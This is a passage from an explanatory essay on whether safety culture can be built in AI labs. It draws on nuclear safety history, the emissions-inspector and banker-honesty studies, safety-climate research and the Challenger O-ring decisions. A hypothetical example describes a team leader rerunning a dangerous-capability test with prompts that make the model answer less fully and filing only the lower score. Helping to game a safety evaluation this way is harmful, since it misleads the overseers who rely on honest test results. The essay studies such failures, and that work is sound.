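# Can safety culture be built inside AI labs? The evidence on norms, cut corners and evaded safety rules

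## What is safety culture, and what is it supposed to do in an AI lab?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that govern how people in an organisation treat safety when it conflicts with their other goals. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and aviation, rail and spaceflight have since adopted it. Some writers on artificial intelligence now argue that AI labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models) need it too. They claim that without it, staff will work around the safety rules, and audits by people independent of the company will produce little but paperwork.

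### From Chernobyl to a definition

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in a summary report on that April's Chernobyl reactor accident. INSAG expanded on the term in 1988, but readers could still take it to mean almost anything, and nobody had explained how to assess it. INSAG tried to fix both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance".

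The word "overriding" means that safety takes priority when it conflicts with output or schedule. The last phrase means that attention should be proportionate, so a mislabelled cupboard should cause less alarm than a failing pump. INSAG then divided safety culture into the framework that managers supply, made up of policies, resources, reporting lines and rewards, and the way staff respond to it. Managers should not reward output alone, or punish errors so harshly that people hide them. Staff should stop and think when a problem arises, and avoid shortcuts. INSAG added that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically.

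INSAG also expected every organisation to read the description of safety culture and reply that it already did all this. So it wrote questions that a visitor could ask a plant's staff. Do people follow the procedure strictly even when a quicker method is available? Do their peers respect them for it? It also suggested watching how managers talk to staff who are worried that a safety problem is delaying a restart.

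The group later revised its account of the accident in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), putting more weight on the reactor's design and less on the operators. It still found the safety culture deficient, but extended that finding from the plant to the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated nuclear power, in a passage that *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) reproduces. On this view, the people who set a schedule or approve a design are as much a part of the safety culture as the people at the controls.

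None of this settled what "safety culture" means. RSSB, Britain's rail safety body, lists several rival definitions in *What is safety culture?*, including "the way we do things around here", and finds no universal one. The US National Academies describe it partly by how far a majority of members direct their attention and effort towards safety. Seven years after the 1991 report, the IAEA (1998) conceded that nobody had adequately summarised what the principle meant in practice. People can use a concept this loose to explain any accident after the fact, which is a reason to define its parts before asking whether it has any effect.

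### Culture, climate, norms and written rules

Suppose a lab has a written rule that any employee may halt a training run on safety grounds. In a survey, nine in ten employees say they believe they could use the rule without harming their careers. The survey measures safety climate, which is what staff say about how much priority safety really gets. Yet in three years nobody has halted a run in the month before a launch, and recruits soon learn that colleagues would think it odd to try. This is a norm, an unwritten expectation in a group about what members do and what they approve of. The norm may rest on a conviction that nobody would write in a handbook or report in a survey, such as that falling behind a rival is the real danger. Safety culture includes both the norm and the conviction, and it largely determines whether anyone will use the rule.

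This picture of layers comes from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) recount in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that the nuclear industry borrowed his distinction between artefacts (what a visitor can see), the beliefs people say they hold, and the assumptions underneath. Schein's advice, quoted on the website *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to look for places where conduct doesn't match policy statements and then ask what drives the conduct.

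Surveys can easily record the values people espouse, but they reveal little about underlying assumptions, because people may not know their own. Culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", says Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser on the subject, in World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. Nuclear reviewers therefore use surveys alongside other methods. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe how the IAEA's visiting teams watch people at work, read documents, interview staff and review the organisation's past decisions. They propose requiring AI developers to offer similar evidence, or to score well enough when independent assessors examine their culture.

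Managers also can't treat safety culture as a separate department. According to a report for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, it is inseparable from the organisation's wider culture, and there is no simple way to change it. If that is right, a company that prizes speed in everything else will struggle to keep its safety work slow and careful.

### What a safety framework asks, and who checks

In an AI lab, the written rules are mainly in the safety framework, the lab's published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Under the framework, researchers are supposed to test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and compare the results with a threshold. If the model crosses the threshold, other staff must put safeguards in place before work continues. In 2023, for example, Anthropic committed not to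 develop models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse until its security was good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them. Wasil and colleagues note that under OpenAI's framework of the same period, safety researchers could send an urgent warning straight to the leadership.

AI labs have mostly been left to check themselves. Manheim and colleagues complained that under that early framework OpenAI did its own monitoring and had no duty to report the results. They also objected that when a model scored too high, the company could add safeguards until it could argue that the model fell below a threshold the company had set. Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, find that many labs disclose too little about their testing and governance for outsiders to verify their claims. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*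 (2026) compares frontier AI, where self-certification is the default, to Boeing, where congressional investigators named self-certification as a central cause of the 737 MAX crashes.

AI companies' safety frameworks contain little about culture itself. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), eight of twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Even the 50% scores were given for modest promises. Anthropic received one for mandatory periodic training in information security, and xAI for stating that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. However, these scores grade only what companies wrote, so a lab's actual culture could be much better or worse than its score.

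### Three ways to fail a rule

Suppose a lab has promised its customers that it will release a new model on Friday. Its framework requires a five-day test of whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a review of the results by a second team, and extra safeguards if the score exceeds a set threshold.

The engineer who runs the test has only two days left, so she asks the model just two fifths of the questions and records this in the log. She reasons that the last three models passed comfortably. She is cutting corners, which means skipping or shortening a required safety step to save time or money, often with no intent to deceive.

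In a second version of the story, the engineer runs the whole test and the model scores above the line. Her team leader repeats the test with added instructions that make the model answer less fully, and files only the lower score. This is circumvention, which means deliberately defeating a rule, test or audit while appearing to comply.

In a third version, the results are honest and complete, but the second team receives them late on Thursday in a ninety-page document. The head of that team signs the review form at midnight without reviewing the results or opening the annex that contains the worrying answers. Box-ticking like this completes a safety procedure on paper without achieving its purpose.

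An auditor who compares the log with the framework will quickly catch the engineer, but may miss the team leader and will pass the midnight signature unless he asks what the review found. The remedies also differ. More time might well stop the engineer from taking the shortcut, while a second form to sign would probably make the reviewer worse. Because the failures differ in these ways, research on one is weak evidence about another. A trial in which hospital staff skip fewer steps does not show that the same intervention would stop a manager from rigging a test.

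### Manheim's argument

In 2023, David Manheim, a researcher at the Technion in Israel, made the case for safety culture in AI labs in a preprint, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, and a short post about it, *Safety culture for AI is important*. The steps of his argument are as follows.

1. Where a company's people do not care about safety, they reduce most safety measures to box-ticking, and the company escapes regulation or makes it useless, as carmakers did when they cheated on emissions tests.
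2. Where they do care, audits, standards and methods of risk analysis help them to become safer.
3. So the worth of an audit or a standard depends on the culture of the company that receives it.
4. AI labs do not yet have a culture of this kind.
5. Cultures can change, and a norm of trying to be safe can transform an industry, partly because it makes careless firms conspicuous.
6. Anyone who wants the other measures to work in AI must therefore give priority to building the culture.

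Manheim does not think this will be easy, and lists obstacles ranging from disagreement about the risks to the habits of start-ups. His historical model is American nuclear power after the near-meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when public pressure led to large reforms. A commenter on the post objected that Chernobyl and Fukushima, both far worse, came afterwards. Neither plant belonged to the American industry that was under that pressure, which weakens the objection.

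The 2025 paper by Manheim and colleagues explains the mechanism behind the first three steps. An audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on what the auditor finds. If the company regards the auditor as an opponent or a nuisance, its staff may deceive the auditor to move forward, or at best do the minimum to fix the defect. In nuclear power and aviation, a safety failure is a business failure, so firms take note of deficiencies and plan improvements around them. Manheim and colleagues predict "adversarial engagement, or at best grudging compliance" until the people who build AI models hold safety as a goal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) raises the same worry, that people will change their behaviour in anticipation of an audit, and also proposes organisational culture as the remedy.

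How well this argument holds up depends first on how strictly one reads its sixth step. On a strict reading, safety culture is a precondition for useful audits, so auditing a careless lab is wasted effort. Manheim and his co-authors do not quite hold this view. They think an auditor can design measures that work in a hostile company, though with great difficulty, and they expect audits to help build safety culture as well as benefit from it. The 2023 post already described some use for audits in making a lack of safety common knowledge. *Auditing of AI* (2024) goes further and treats improving safety culture as the main objective of a safety audit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which cites Manheim's preprint, also gives auditors the task of assessing safety culture. But if audits can produce safety culture, it does not always have to come first. The milder reading, that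 an audit achieves more in a company that cares about safety, is easier to defend but less striking.

The nuclear example raises a second difficulty. "Safety failures are business failures" is a statement about money. Perhaps airlines care about safety because a crash can ruin them. If so, a law that made failure expensive for AI labs would make them safer, and culture would matter much less. Manheim's argument holds only if culture contributes something that penalties do not.

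Box-ticking can also have an innocent explanation. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, which discusses safety rules inside AI organisations, argues that people learn to tune rules out when rules slow them down for poor reasons, and that a protocol should separate the important rules from those that merely protect somebody from blame. Someone who signs a safety form as a formality may care a good deal about safety but have already signed many pointless forms that month.

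According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), safety culture makes safety actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one, but somebody still has to take those actions. Culture is not itself a tool that an organisation can deploy. If this is right, a lab cannot build a culture first and add audits later, because people learn what is legitimate by seeing what happens to colleagues who use the safety procedures.

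### What evidence could test

The case for safety culture in AI labs depends on five empirical claims, most of all the first. The third could be false without undermining the others, since a lab might benefit from better norms even if audits worked well without them.

1. Norms affect rule-breaking. Where colleagues keep to costly rules, a person should break fewer of them, and the difference should remain after researchers allow for penalties, workload and the kind of people the organisation hires. If it disappears, "culture" is only a name for those other things.
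2. People can change norms on purpose. A correlation between good norms and good conduct will not establish this. It takes attempts at change, preferably with a comparison group, in which conduct improves as well as survey answers, and in which the improvement lasts after the organisers have gone home.
3. Audits fail without such norms. The telling cases are careless firms under strict inspection. If inspectors with real powers make such firms safer, then the strict reading of Manheim's argument is false, whatever happens in firms that already care.
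4. The findings carry over to AI labs. Most of the research comes from workplaces where the hazard is familiar and the correct procedure is known. A result from a hospital ward bears on an AI lab only if the thing that made it work there, such as quick and visible feedback on mistakes, has some counterpart in the lab.
5. Observers can tell when a culture has changed. A lab can publish a new policy and lift its survey scores within a few months. INSAG assumed in 1991 that attitudes leave tangible signs, and in a lab the most informative would be costly ones, such as a postponed release or a manager who loses a bonus over a skipped test. Outsiders can use those signs only if the lab lets them see its decisions.

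## Do workplace norms change how often people break rules?

Researchers can separate the effect of a company's norms from the effects of its incentives and hiring by following people as they change workplaces or by running experiments. Most safety research instead compares what workers say about safety with how they behave or how often they get hurt, which doesn't establish the direction of cause and effect.

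### Inspectors who change garages

In many American cities, a car must pass an exhaust test, often at a private garage that wants to keep the driver's business. An inspector can illegally help a car pass by temporarily adjusting the engine or testing a cleaner car in its place. In *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, Pierce and Snyder (2008) studied more than three million of these tests, from the urban areas of one northern state in 2003 and 2004, to find out whether inspectors became more lenient when they worked at lenient garages.

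The test records do not show fraud directly. Pierce and Snyder calculated how often each garage passed cars of similar model, age and mileage, and treated an unusually high pass rate as a probable sign of cheating. There is other evidence that inspectors manipulate results. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, report that when a state tightened its limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed at once. The garages also differed by more than luck. When the two researchers reassigned cars to garages at random, 25 times over, the resulting pass rates always varied less than the real ones. (They also mention that a third of the garages lay more than one standard deviation out on the random distribution, but a bell curve would put about a third there anyway.)

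Lenient inspectors may seek out lenient employers, so a garage full of them isn't enough to show that the workplace has a norm of leniency. Inspectors who work at more than one garage provide a better test. An inspector has the same upbringing and conscience at both garages, so if she passes more cars at the second, and the cars are similar, the garage is probably the cause. Pierce and Snyder found 1,104 inspectors who had worked at more than one garage. For each inspector, they first measured a garage's leniency using only her colleagues' tests, because including her own would have automatically made her resemble the garage. Then they compared her pass rate there with her pass rate elsewhere.

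Inspectors who moved to a garage with a pass rate ten percentage points higher raised their own pass rates by about 1.8 points. Other versions of the calculation gave between one and just over two points. Inspectors therefore mostly kept their old habits, moving less than a fifth of the way towards their new colleagues' pass rate. The effect is still not trivial. Inspectors pass 93.5% of cars on average, so a typical one fails 65 in a thousand and would fail about 47 after such a move.

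The influence was more than three times as strong at garages that did over 1,000 tests in the two years as at smaller ones. Inspectors who did many tests themselves adjusted much less than those who did few. Pierce and Snyder also found a stronger influence at chains than at independent garages, although that difference could be due to chance. Inspectors adjusted almost at once, and there was no sign that the shift grew after the first month. Pierce and Snyder conclude that the garages mainly changed what inspectors did, not what they believed was right. If so, the effect has little to do with the deep assumptions in Schein's account of culture, and it could reverse just as quickly when an inspector leaves.

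Incentives could produce the same pattern. A new employer may pay or threaten its inspectors differently, and Pierce and Snyder say they cannot separate these incentives from company policy or coworkers' norms. They expect all three to play a part. Incentives certainly matter in this trade. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin found that misreporting at Chilean inspection stations appeared as soon as the stations had to compete for customers, and that approval rates fell when a single operator ran each market.

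The inspectors also weren't assigned to garages at random. Someone who has already decided to bend the rules may look for a garage that allows it, and a lenient newcomer may make her colleagues more lenient. Pierce and Snyder point out that a newcomer's influence should matter least at big garages and for inspectors who do few tests, which is where they found the largest effects. Their study is strong evidence that a workplace changes how often the same person breaks a rule, but weaker evidence that norms cause the change.

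### Bankers and the coin toss

*Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) describes an experiment that held pay constant. The researchers randomly split 128 employees of a large international bank into two groups. One group answered questions about their jobs, and the other about matters such as how much television they watched. The idea was that people have several identities, each with its own norms, and that questions about work would make the employees think more about their norms as bankers.

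Participants then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, and they knew beforehand which side would win. To imitate competition in banking, the researchers paid out only if a participant's total at least matched that of someone drawn from an earlier trial. Nobody could tell whether a given person had lied, but honest reports from a group should average 50% wins.

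The 67 bankers who had answered neutral questions reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, about what chance would produce. The 61 who had been thinking about work reported winning 58.2%, or about two thirds of an extra win per person. Cohn and colleagues estimate that 26% of this second group cheated. The same procedure had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, so thinking about work does not make everyone dishonest. Questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students either, which suggests that thinking about money did not cause the bankers' cheating.

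The experiment shows less clearly what changed in the bankers. In a separate test with 142 bank employees, thinking about work did not alter how many wins they expected other bankers to report, so the questions may not have worked by reminding bankers of how their colleagues behave. Thinking about work did change how much they agreed that financial success determines social status. People may associate that value with banking, but it is not quite the same as an expectation about what colleagues do or approve of.

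Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the task with six times as many bankers as the original study, 620 in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. They found some dishonesty in both places, but bankers who had been thinking about their jobs did not report significantly more wins than the others and were not significantly more materialistic.

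The two studies differed in several ways. The later one offered a maximum prize of about $140 rather than the original's $200, and its participants knew it was about norms and attitudes among professionals. The reminder may also have failed in the Middle East. To check whether it worked, the researchers asked people to complete word fragments, expecting those thinking about banking to write "stock" and "broker". In the Middle East, 47 of the 71 people in the reminded group wrote "clock" instead of "stock". In the Asia Pacific sample, the reminder did produce more banking words, but the reported coin tosses barely changed. Among participants who said they did not know of this kind of research, those reminded of work reported 5.3 wins in ten and the rest 5.2.

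Which banks took part may matter more than any of this. Rahwan and colleagues approached 27 financial institutions, many of which worried about what the study might find. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) adds that 14 were investment banks, and that only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that these two had a sound culture. The original result may therefore have been due to chance in a small sample, or it may have been true of the original bank but not of the two that volunteered. Nobody can settle this while the banks most worth studying can decline. An AI lab with something to hide would have the same reason to keep researchers out.

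Even a perfect replication would have been weaker evidence about culture than these papers' titles suggest. The bankers in the control groups had worked at the same banks for just as long. If a bank's culture made its people dishonest all the time, it would raise the reported wins in both groups, and the experiment would find no difference between them. The method can detect only the part of a culture's effect that a few questions trigger. In *Bad bankers no more?*, Huber and Huber gave 415 finance professionals a choice between a costly truth and a lie. They too found that honesty depended on the context the instructions gave for the choice.

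Rahwan and colleagues also examined norms more directly by asking bankers in the replication how many wins they thought their coworkers would report. In the Middle Eastern sample, those who expected more wins from their coworkers also reported more themselves. But the researchers asked after the coin tosses, so bankers who had just cheated had a motive to believe that others cheated too.

### What safety surveys predict

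Research on safety climate is much larger, and the rules it covers are closer to those that concern an AI lab. In a typical survey, researchers ask workers whether their company puts productivity ahead of health and safety, then compare the answers with how well people follow safety rules or how many get hurt. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, complained that their field had struggled for 25 years to show a link between safety climate and safety performance.

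By the end of the 2000s, meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had linked safety climate to both safety behaviour and accidents. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) separated behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment and reporting hazards, from outcomes such as injuries. Behaviour was most strongly linked to workers' safety knowledge and their motivation to work safely, with safety climate close behind. Accidents and injuries were most strongly linked to the climate of the work group.

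Christian and colleagues explain this with a chain of causes. A good climate gives people knowledge and motivation, these lead them to behave safely, and safe behaviour prevents accidents. The pooled correlations fit this chain, but they would also fit some others, because a correlation doesn't show which factor causes the other.

The average view within a group correlated more strongly with injuries than individual workers' views did. This is expected if norms matter, because a norm belongs to a group, and one worker who privately puts safety first will have little effect on a crew that thinks otherwise. But the stronger correlation could also come from averaging itself. Averaging twenty answers removes much of the noise from bad moods and misread questions, and a less noisy measure will correlate better with almost anything.

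*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, in which a better safety climate went with fewer injuries. The correlation was −0.22 in studies that counted injuries from before the climate survey and −0.33 in studies that counted injuries after it. In their own analysis, Beus and colleagues found that the most robust predictor of injuries was how committed workers thought their managers were to safety. The link between climate and injuries was weaker when researchers counted injuries over longer periods.

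Researchers have since treated the question as largely settled. In a meta-analysis of what shapes safety climate, He et al. (2019) call safety climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", but they base this on the 2009 and 2010 meta-analyses and similar ones. That evidence supports the word "predictor" but does not establish that safety climate causes those outcomes.

### A correlation of −0.2 in plain terms

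If the correlation between a building site's safety climate and its injury rate is −0.2, differences in climate account for 4% of the variance in injury rates (−0.2 squared is 0.04). Variance measures how widely the rates are spread. For Clarke's figure of −0.33, the share is 11%.

If 200 such sites were ranked by survey score, a correlation of −0.2 with injury rates would put about 44 of the 100 better-scoring sites above the median injury rate, compared with 56 of the 100 worse-scoring sites, assuming roughly bell-shaped data. If climate were unrelated to injuries, each group would have about 50. An inspector who could visit only half the sites would therefore find a few more of the high-injury ones by choosing those with low scores than by choosing at random, but a good score would not be enough to show that any single site was safe.

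Correlations with rare events tend to be small even when the effect is large, so the 4% is not a reason to dismiss safety climate. Nor does it mean that a poor climate causes 4% of injuries. If 4 in every 100 workers are hurt each year where the climate is poor, and 2 in every 100 where it is good, the risk is twice as high in the poor climate. Yet with equal numbers of workers in each, the correlation between an individual worker's climate and injury is only about −0.06, which is a third of one per cent of the variance.

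A correlation of −0.2 between survey scores and injuries also does not show that managers who raise their scores will have fewer injuries. The same correlation would appear if injuries had lowered the scores.

### Which comes first, the climate or the injury?

Beus and colleagues argue that research on safety climate often counted injuries from the months or years before a survey and then presented climate as their cause. This is a problem because injuries can change how workers answer the survey. For example, if a load falls from a crane in March and breaks a worker's leg, many of his colleagues may write in an April survey that the company neglects safety. They may be right, but the accident has changed their answers, whatever the company's norms were in February.

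A later analysis separated studies of individuals from studies of groups. At the level of the group or organisation, past injuries predicted safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Clarke's figures had suggested the opposite, but she had combined the two kinds of study. This matters for anyone hoping to use climate surveys as an early warning, because a low score may reflect an accident that managers already know about.

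Counting only the injuries that follow a survey removes this problem, but it doesn't show that safety climate causes injuries. A site with rotten scaffolding may have many injuries one year, poor survey results the next and many more injuries the year after, all because of the scaffolding. Some questionnaires add to the problem by asking how dangerous the job is, and an oil rig is dangerous however well its managers behave. Beus and colleagues found that surveys with more questions unrelated to safety climate correlated more strongly with injuries, so part of the published link comes from those questions.

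Another problem is that the same person often reports both the workplace norms and the rule-breaking. In *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes*, Lyu, Hon and colleagues (2018) used a questionnaire to ask 289 Nepalese and Pakistani construction workers in Hong Kong what they thought of safety on their site, how often they followed safety rules, and how many injuries and near misses they had had in the past twelve months. Workers who rated their site's safety climate higher also reported following the rules more, and those who reported safer behaviour reported fewer injuries.

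A worker who likes his employer, or who wants to please the researchers, will tend to give the flattering answer to all three questions. One who resents his foreman may give the unflattering answer to all three. Either habit creates a correlation between the answers even if climate and conduct are unrelated. Lyu and colleagues kept managers out of the room and promised anonymity, which should reduce the fear of punishment but wouldn't stop a worker's general mood from affecting his answers.

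This weakness most affects the evidence on rule-following. Employers keep some incomplete records of injuries, but hardly anyone records skipped steps, so researchers usually have to ask workers about them. Manheim's argument about AI labs depends on evidence about rule-following, for which injuries are only a substitute. In this one respect, the emissions study is more useful than a large number of questionnaires, because it has records of what each inspector did to each car. The surest way to find out whether climate has any effect is to change it deliberately and observe the results, as some researchers have tried to do.

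### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

Most of the injuries in these studies are ordinary, from slips and trips to accidents that keep somebody off work for a while. People who want a safety culture in AI labs are worried about something else. A crew whose members remind each other to wear harnesses will have fewer falls, but that habit won't fix a dangerous reactor design or stop managers from approving a launch on bad data. Griffin and Curcuruto note that reviewers of major accidents consistently find fault with how the organisation was managed. However, these reviewers start with an accident and work backwards. They seldom visit companies that had the same faults and no accident, so nobody knows how many such companies there are.

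A study by Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) comes closer to the hazard in question. They compared safety-culture surveys at US nuclear plants with measures of how safely the plants were running, and found that the two were correlated. This is useful because they compared whole organisations that all run a technology that could cause a disaster. But US plants had no reactor accidents in those years, so they had to measure performance by lesser problems, such as unplanned shutdowns. It is plausible but unproven that plants with fewer of these problems are also less likely to melt down. The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because a recent shutdown may affect how staff answer the survey.

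The evidence is also limited because the United States has had only about sixty nuclear sites in recent decades. With sixty cases, a measured correlation of −0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.05 and −0.5. There are far fewer leading AI labs, so comparing their survey scores with their safety records could not show much even if all of them took part. A large lab could learn more by comparing its own teams. It could follow engineers as they move between teams, as Pierce and Snyder followed inspectors, and count how often each engineer shortens a required test.

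## How does breaking a safety rule become normal?

Counting shortened tests works only while the people running the tests still see shortening one as a breach. In some organisations, they stop seeing it that way. A team departs from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions the departure becomes the new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

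### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each of the space shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. NASA also required such systems to be fail-safe, meaning that a mission could still end safely after a part failed.

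In tests in 1977, a joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed, which could leave the backup ring too loose to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more warnings over the next fifteen months, and the Commission found no reply to either.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, but the shuttle landed safely. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not work once the pressure rose. They reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could kill the crew. The joint now broke the fail-safe rule, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

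In February 1984 a shuttle came back with burns in two joints. Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. Marshall's records therefore listed the damage as no obstacle to further launches. NASA had gone from tolerating no damage to tolerating 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5%. The following January, after the coldest launch so far, inspectors found that gas had got past primary rings and that heat had reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". In April 1985 a primary ring at a booster's nozzle never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, but the backup ring held.

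Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which was supposed to stop flights until engineers had solved the problem or shown that it would not recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights.

In each round, engineers found damage, studied it, declared it acceptable and flew again. They compared new damage with what earlier flights had survived, instead of with the original expectation of no damage. Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the criteria for flying had loosened as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that this had happened with the ring that never sealed. The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, called the process "a kind of Russian roulette". He also rejected the claim that the rings had a safety margin. He argued that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through,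 the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam should not have cracked at all.

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more common. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to look for leaks. Higher pressure made the test more reliable, but it blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later came through them. As the test pressure at the nozzle rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Witnesses from both organisations told the Commission they had known of the connection.

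### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings would be too stiff in the cold to seal in time. On a conference call that evening, Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any flight. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying.

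Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation.

At earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that the booster was ready. Lund told the Commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he did not notice the change until days later. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against the launch, was asked on the call to put a number on his concern and could not. That uncertainty would normally have been a reason to wait, but that night it weakened his case for a delay.

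The engineers also had better evidence than they used. On the call, people compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged rings. Damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so cold did not seem to matter much. The pattern became obvious when the Commission included the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but there had been only three incidents of damage in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

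### Did NASA follow its rules?

The Commission found that NASA had followed its review process for the flight "in a procedural sense". Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and managers at successive levels met on schedule. The O-rings were not mentioned anywhere in the resulting paperwork, which was several inches thick.

Following rules gave so little protection partly because the rules could be waived, as the waivers show most clearly. NASA prohibited flying with an unresolved critical fault, but it also had a procedure for waiving that rule. Mulloy was responsible both for having the boosters ready to fly and for deciding whether to waive the rule, so he could keep launching without breaking any rule about who could grant a waiver.

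The managers did not always follow the rules, although Vaughan describes them as "quite moral and rule abiding" (quoted in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, the philosopher Robert Allinson's hostile 1998 review of her book). The Commission found that nobody had entered the first O-ring burn, in 1981, in Marshall's system for tracking problems. NASA's rules required Marshall to tell the next level of management about the launch constraint, but it did not. Five days before the launch, somebody marked the O-ring problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

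The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top managers would have launched if they had known all the facts, so stricter obedience to the reporting rules might have saved the crew. But it would have worked by bringing the problem to people who had not spent four years getting used to it. The managers closest to the boosters were already following a standard that had slipped.

### Mistake or calculation?

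The main rival to Vaughan's account is that managers are "amoral calculators" who break a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Heavier penalties should restrain such managers, and safety culture would then add little, which was one of the difficulties for Manheim's argument. Penalties should have less effect if, as Vaughan argues, people no longer believe they are breaking a rule.

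*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) reviews evidence for and against the idea that misconduct in organizations is a calculated choice. Executives who fixed prices for heavy electrical equipment in the United States said they had known it was illegal. In Vaughan's account of the Ford Pinto, company documents weighed the cost of redesigning the car against a figure for the lives that would be lost without a redesign. But Grabosky examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. Interviews and surveys of managers have also found that the threat of punishment has little or no effect, although one set of surveys found some effect in some situations.

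This does not settle the question for AI labs. Grabosky's cases all come from the public sector, and a lab that competes for customers and investors is in some ways closer to Ford. The surveys are also artificial. As Vaughan points out, researchers tell managers that an act is a violation and spell out the possible gains and losses, which seldom happens at work.

The most useful evidence about Challenger is what people wrote and did before the accident, because afterwards everyone involved had a motive to say they had thought the launch was safe. Some of it supports Vaughan. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall managers gave NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were hiding a gamble. Boisjoly himself had been willing to continue flights in normal conditions, because tests suggested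 that the backup ring would seal in the first fraction of a second. Losing a shuttle would also have been a catastrophe for both organisations, so even a ruthless manager would have launched only if he thought the risk was small. He would have based that judgment on an estimate that years of successful flights had distorted.

Allinson uses Vaughan's own evidence to argue that NASA knowingly put cost ahead of safety. She writes that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" and cut spending on tests. Allinson also objects that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. The Commission's findings support part of his case. NASA chose Thiokol mainly for its low cost, although its proposal ranked last of four for design, development and verification. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed joint could kill people. Allinson thinks that calling the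 result a "mistake" hides the responsibility of the people who made these choices.

Each account can be true of different people. The officials who set budgets and chose contractors traded safety against cost. The managers on the conference call mostly seem to have believed the joint would hold, though Boisjoly's memo shows they had been told plainly what would happen if it did not. An AI lab could likewise have directors who knowingly set a short testing schedule and engineers who, after several releases, no longer think it is short. A fine might change the directors' minds, but the engineers would need a reason to see the schedule as a problem again.

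### Four mechanisms and the AI labs

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett and colleagues, September 2026) argues that AI labs are exposed to the same drift. It draws four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure and illustrates them with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX.

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until the people who want caution have to prove their case. Barkett and colleagues see this in the competition between labs and between the United States and China, where a safety test may delay a release.
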